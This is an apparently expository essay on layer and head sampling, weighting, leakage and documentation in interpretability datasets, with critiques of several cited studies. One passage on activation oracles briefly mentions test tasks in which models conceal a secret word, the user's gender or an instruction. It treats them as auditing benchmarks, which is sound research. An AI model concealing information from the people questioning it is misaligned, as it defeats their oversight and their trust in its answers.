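Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a model's heads are local, meaning that they attend mainly to nearby tokens. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads. Half of the 96 heads in the first six layers are local, and so are a tenth of the other 288. The true share is:

(0.5 × 96 + 0.1 × 288) / 384 = 0.20

The researcher samples 80 heads, 40 from the first six layers and 40 from the rest. On average, 20 of the first 40 and 4 of the second 40 are local, so the estimated local share is 24/80, or 30%. This estimate is too high because the first six layers contain a quarter of the model's heads but provide half of the sample.

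Inverse-probability weights correct the error by counting each sampled head as the number of heads it represents. An early head represents 96/40 = 2.4 heads and a later one 288/40 = 7.2:

(20 × 2.4 + 4 × 7.2) / (40 × 2.4 + 40 × 7.2) = 76.8 / 384 = 0.20

The correction works only if every head had some chance of being selected and the researcher knows that chance. If the sample left out the last six layers, the researcher could not learn what was in them by reweighting the sampled heads. The correction also fails for heads that someone picked by eye, because their chance of selection is unknown.

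Sampling some layers more heavily can still be a good choice. The table gives the standard errors for 80 heads in this example, assuming independent draws.

| Design | Share of local heads | Difference between early and later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 4.5 points | about 12 points |
| 20 early heads, 60 later ones | 4.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 40 early heads, 40 later ones, weighted | 4.1 points | 9.2 points |

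Taking half the sample from the early layers barely affects the precision of the estimated overall share and makes the comparison between early and later layers noticeably more precise.

### Why 64 heads can be worth 16

Heads in the same layer often resemble one another more than heads in different layers do, so a sample from a few layers carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose a researcher takes m heads from each of k layers, and ρ is the correlation between heads in the same layer on whatever the researcher measures. The sample is then worth this many independent heads:

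effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Sampling all 16 heads from each of four layers gives 64 heads. If ρ, the correlation between heads in the same layer, is 0.2, their effective sample size is 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.2), or 16. Sampling four heads from each of 16 layers also gives 64 heads, but with an effective sample size of 40. Layers with more heads wouldn't help much, because with four layers and this correlation the effective sample size can't exceed 4/0.2, or 20.

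A correlation of 0.2 is easy to reach. In the example with local heads, the contrast between early and later layers alone produces a correlation of 0.19. The correlation probably also varies with depth, since Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers have more similar attention patterns than heads in the middle.

This correction matters when a researcher generalises from the sampled layers to the whole model. It is unnecessary if the researcher measures every head in four layers and makes claims only about those four.

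### Attention patterns from Java code

Items from the same text are also related, which creates a trade-off between heads and texts. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, where they collected attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of open code models, as the models filled in missing pieces of Java programs. They treated each pattern as an image and trained a vision model to reconstruct it from the visible half.

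The 3-billion-parameter model has 30 layers of 24 heads, so one text produces 720 patterns. The team kept six heads, or a quarter, from every layer because earlier work suggested that layers behave differently. At 180 patterns per text, a training set of 72 million patterns can cover 400,000 texts, compared with 100,000 with every head. The sample needs no weighting because all the layers have the same number of heads.

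The choice of training data might matter more than the sampling of layers. The team trained the vision model only on patterns from correct predictions, in case unusual patterns from wrong ones disrupted training. It then applied the model to a second dataset, half of which came from wrong predictions. If those do have unusual patterns, the model's training data included none like them. A classifier that used the resulting patterns distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. The paper doesn't test whether training on patterns from both correct and wrong predictions would have changed this accuracy.

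The second dataset included every head, with 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks. This gave 79 million patterns for the smallest model and 211 million for the largest, too many to cluster together, so the team clustered each head's patterns separately. The results show how varied each head's patterns are, with especially high variety in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. But similar clusters in different heads aren't linked, so the results don't directly show how common a given pattern is in each layer.

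Katzy and colleagues also tested transfer between models. On patterns from the 15-billion-parameter model, vision models trained on patterns from the two smaller models had reconstruction errors 22 to 26% higher than the vision model trained on the large model's patterns. The training data included every layer, so this experiment can't show whether the method would work on layers left out of training.

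### Picking extreme cases

Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, plots every head by its score on a chosen measure. They recommend starting with heads at the extremes, since these often do something interpretable. This finds examples efficiently, but it can't show how common such heads are. For instance, they acknowledge that they picked their early head with three functions because those functions separated cleanly.

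The choice of texts can add a second selection effect. For instance, a dataset that stored only each head's top examples would have missed the answer-selecting head's role in multiple-choice questions. HeadVis is publicly available for every head in Gemma 3 1B, so other researchers can sample heads at random and check how typical the published cases are.

Bali and colleagues criticise the habit of studying single heads without establishing that they are representative. Trying to fix this by keeping only heads that reappear when the model is retrained could remove some of the most important ones. They found that in deeper layers, the least stable heads tended to be more important than others in the same layer.

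Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, gave Qwen3-32B the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats, such as Boolean expressions and plain English. For each format, they showed attention patterns from three heads in each of three fixed layers, choosing the heads whose attention weights had the highest, median and lowest variance.

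They label layer 6 of the 64-layer model "early processing", layer 24 "middle processing" and layer 48 "output generation". These layers are at relative depths of 0.09, 0.38 and 0.75. The figures show nothing from the last quarter of the model, which comes after the "output generation" layer.

Variance also isn't a good guide to what a head does. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so for a text of N tokens the average weight is always 1/N. The variance is highest when every token puts all its weight on a single token. A head that attends only to BOS and one that attends only to the previous token both reach this maximum, so the head with the highest variance could be an attention sink. And because the team selected heads separately for each format, a difference between two patterns may come from comparing different heads.

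The paper's other measurements cover depth better. Its two numerical measures of attention average over all layers, and it compares hidden states at layers 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64, where layer 0 is the embedding. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the 15 formats scored 0.94 at layer 0 and 0.93 at layer 64. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never merges the formats, but the embedding score shows that the formats, which use different tokens, were already separated before the first layer ran.

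### Describing every head or neuron

Sampling is unnecessary if describing every item is affordable. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that imitate attention heads. They covered all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for about $150 in model fees. They scored each program by its overlap with the head's real attention:

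overlap = Σ min(real weight, program's weight) / Σ max(real weight, program's weight)

A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical. Each head's final program is the best one from the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. The average score was 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in the Llama model.

In GPT-2, heads in later layers were generally easier to imitate with programs, but part of this trend may come from heads that use the first token as an attention sink. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, a program that always attends to that token overlaps with it by 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. If the head puts only 60% there, the overlap is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. A layer with many sink heads would therefore score well even if nobody understood its other heads.

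Some evidence suggests that the highest scores do belong to sinks. When Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with their programs, starting with the best matches, perplexity rose by as little as 16% once a quarter of the heads had been replaced. But in TinyLlama, setting those heads' outputs to zero raised perplexity by about the same amount up to roughly that point. They conclude that the best-matched heads are largely sinks whose contribution the model can nearly do without. Replacing a random quarter of the heads would have been a harder test.

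The labels may also be unreliable in early layers. The paper reports that programs that attend to the first token are the most common kind in GPT-2's early layers, but Vig and Belinkov found little attention to the first token in the initial layers of the same model. This may be because every head gets the label of its best program even if the match is poor, and the early heads had the poorest matches. Reporting each label with its score, or leaving low-scoring heads unlabelled, would make comparisons between layers more reliable.

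The best-known neuron dataset comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the score measured how well a model could use the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The trend here was the opposite, and the team suggested that later layers are harder to explain. The two projects studied different components of different models with different scores, so neither trend shows that a layer is easy or hard to understand in general. How often an item is active can also affect the score, as McDougall and colleagues found for features.

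When explanation scores vary by layer, keeping only the high-scoring explanations changes the dataset's mix of layers. Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each, and 20% of the explanations pass in the first layer but 5% pass in the second. The filtered dataset then contains 200 neurons from the first layer and 50 from the second, so 80% of it comes from the first. Publishing the pass rate for each layer lets users correct for this.

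### Models trained to describe activations

A newer kind of dataset pairs activations with questions and answers, to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) built 16,732 examples. In one, Llama 3 8B Instruct is told to be a pirate, and the question is how it will speak. They took all the activations from layer 15 of 32, which they chose by testing different layers.

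*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) used about a million examples, with activations drawn equally from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, and included the layer number in each question. It also rescaled every vector before inserting it into the describing model, so the larger norms of deep layers couldn't dominate. It used these three depths for three open models, but a single middle layer for Claude Haiku 3.5.

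On simple classification questions, such as whether a sentence is positive, the three depths worked about equally well. Depth mattered more on three tasks unlike the training data, in which models conceal a secret word, the user's gender or an instruction. Activations from 50% depth gave better results than those from 75% on all three, a difference that would not have shown up in a comparison limited to familiar tasks.

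Sampling at only three depths can also miss the best layer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on different layers with the same amount of data. Performance peaked at layer 22 of 36, a relative depth of 0.61, between two of the original depths. This layer scored 0.025 higher than layer 18 on the team's benchmark, and reading layers 21 to 25 together increased the gain to 0.05.

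Both gains are modest, and the first may be slightly inflated because the team chose the layer using the benchmark. The second may come partly from giving the oracle more vectors. The team found that supplying activations from more token positions reduced false claims, and five layers provide five vectors per token. A fairer comparison would take the same number of vectors from one layer. Replacing the LatentQA examples with new ones that had better questions helped more than either change in layers, raising the score from 0.244 to 0.310.

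Bauer and colleagues suspect that many of the older questions asked about details that the activations don't contain, which would teach the oracle to guess. Choosing layers carelessly could have the same effect. If a question asks for the gist of a paragraph and the oracle is given the last token's vector from layer 2, attention has had few layers in which to move the gist to that token, so the oracle can't read the correct answer from its input.

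### Layers left out of training

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on layers that weren't in the training data. Classification stayed strong at 33% and 66% depth but became much worse at 0% and 10%.

The successful tests were fairly easy because their depths lie between trained ones. If each layer added an unrelated vector of equal length to the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the streams at 25% and 33% depth would be √(25/33), or 0.87. It would be 0.94 between 66% and 75%, but only 0.63 between 10% and 25%. Real layers are usually more similar than this, but the pattern should be the same. The results support filling small gaps between trained layers, but they don't show that an oracle works outside the trained range, and the team reports no test deeper than 75%.

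The team gives two possible reasons for the failure in early layers: those layers contain less of the relevant information, and the oracle was never trained on them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) helps separate the two because it trains a new adapter for each layer it tests. It compared layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, and the middle-to-late layers still worked best, so a lack of training on early layers can't be the whole explanation. However, each answer relied on the vector at a single token, so the early layers might do better if the describing model could read the whole text.

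The same paper includes a control that removes the activations but keeps the trained describing model. This version still did much better at classification than the untrained model, presumably by learning which answers are common, but it remained much weaker at recovering facts. A comparison between layers should include this baseline because it shows how much of each layer's score comes from the question alone.

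### Leakage between layers

If a dataset stores the same text at every layer and a researcher splits its rows at random, most test rows will not be new examples, because the streams at neighbouring layers are so similar that the training data will contain a near-copy. With 80% of the rows in training, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains the same token as a given middle-layer test vector from the layer before, the layer after, or both.

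When a dataset includes activations from several layers of the same text, all of them should go on the same side of the train/test split. This matters most when the label describes the text, as sentiment does. A text that is positive at layer 19 is also positive at layer 20, so a probe or describing model can score well by memorizing texts. A test of transfer to a new layer should also use new texts, and there should be a few layers between the new layer and the nearest training layer. In datasets of features, copies of one feature from neighbouring layers should likewise stay on the same side of the split.

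These figures measure how often near-copies occur, but not how much they raise a score. A researcher can measure the increase by training the same model on both kinds of split and comparing the scores.

Pan and colleagues describe a different kind of leakage. When a prompt contains an instruction such as "be a pirate", the describing model can read the word "pirate" directly from the residual stream at that word. They left out the instruction's activations in part of the training data so that the describing model had to rely on the instruction's effect on later tokens. The shortcut is probably easiest in early layers, where the stream still consists mostly of the embedding, so it could make those layers look more informative than they are.

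### What BOS tokens do to a dataset

A decoder's BOS vector at a given layer is the same in every text, so a dataset of 10,000 texts that includes BOS contains 10,000 identical rows per layer. Splitting by text still leaves these rows in both the training and test data. BOS vectors also contain no information about the text, so questions about the text can't be answered from a BOS vector alone.

In texts of 64 tokens, BOS makes up 1.6% of the rows, but it can dominate results that depend on vector length, as Delisle and Tan found in Llama 3.1 8B. Rescaling the vectors removes the difference in length, but the identical BOS rows remain.

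In attention patterns, a few tokens receive most of the weight. These large values dominate a squared error computed on the raw weights, much as late layers dominate a crosscoder's loss without rescaling. Katzy and colleagues took the logarithm of the weights before training, and a version without this step failed to reconstruct the hidden parts of the patterns.

Deleting BOS tokens would discard useful information, such as which heads act as sinks. It is better to keep them and mark them, along with any others with extreme norms, so that users can compute results with and without them.

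### What the documentation should state

Experiments have shown that results can depend on the layers in a dataset, on whether a new layer lies within the trained range, and on how the dataset handles extreme values. The advice on weights, clustering and leakage comes from statistical reasoning, and its importance will vary between datasets. Users can check all of this only if the documentation includes the following:

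- **Layers.** The exact model, its number of layers, whether counting starts at 0 or 1, whether the embedding counts as a layer, and the relative depth of every layer used. If the model mixes several kinds of attention, the type of each layer should be listed too.
- **Measurement point.** Whether activations come from the residual stream or from a sublayer's output, whether they were taken before or after normalisation, and any later rescaling.
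- **Selection.** How many items each layer contains, how many the dataset includes, and each item's chance of selection or its weight. If someone chose items by eye or by an extreme score, the documentation should say how.
- **Filters.** Every rule that removed items, such as keeping only correct predictions or high-scoring explanations, with the number left in each layer before and after.
- **Texts and tokens.** Where the texts came from, whether every layer uses the same texts, which token positions are included, and how BOS and other extreme tokens are marked.
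- **Splits and results.** Whether the training and test sets share texts, layers or copies of features, along with scores for each layer, a baseline without activations, and any tests on layers left out of training.
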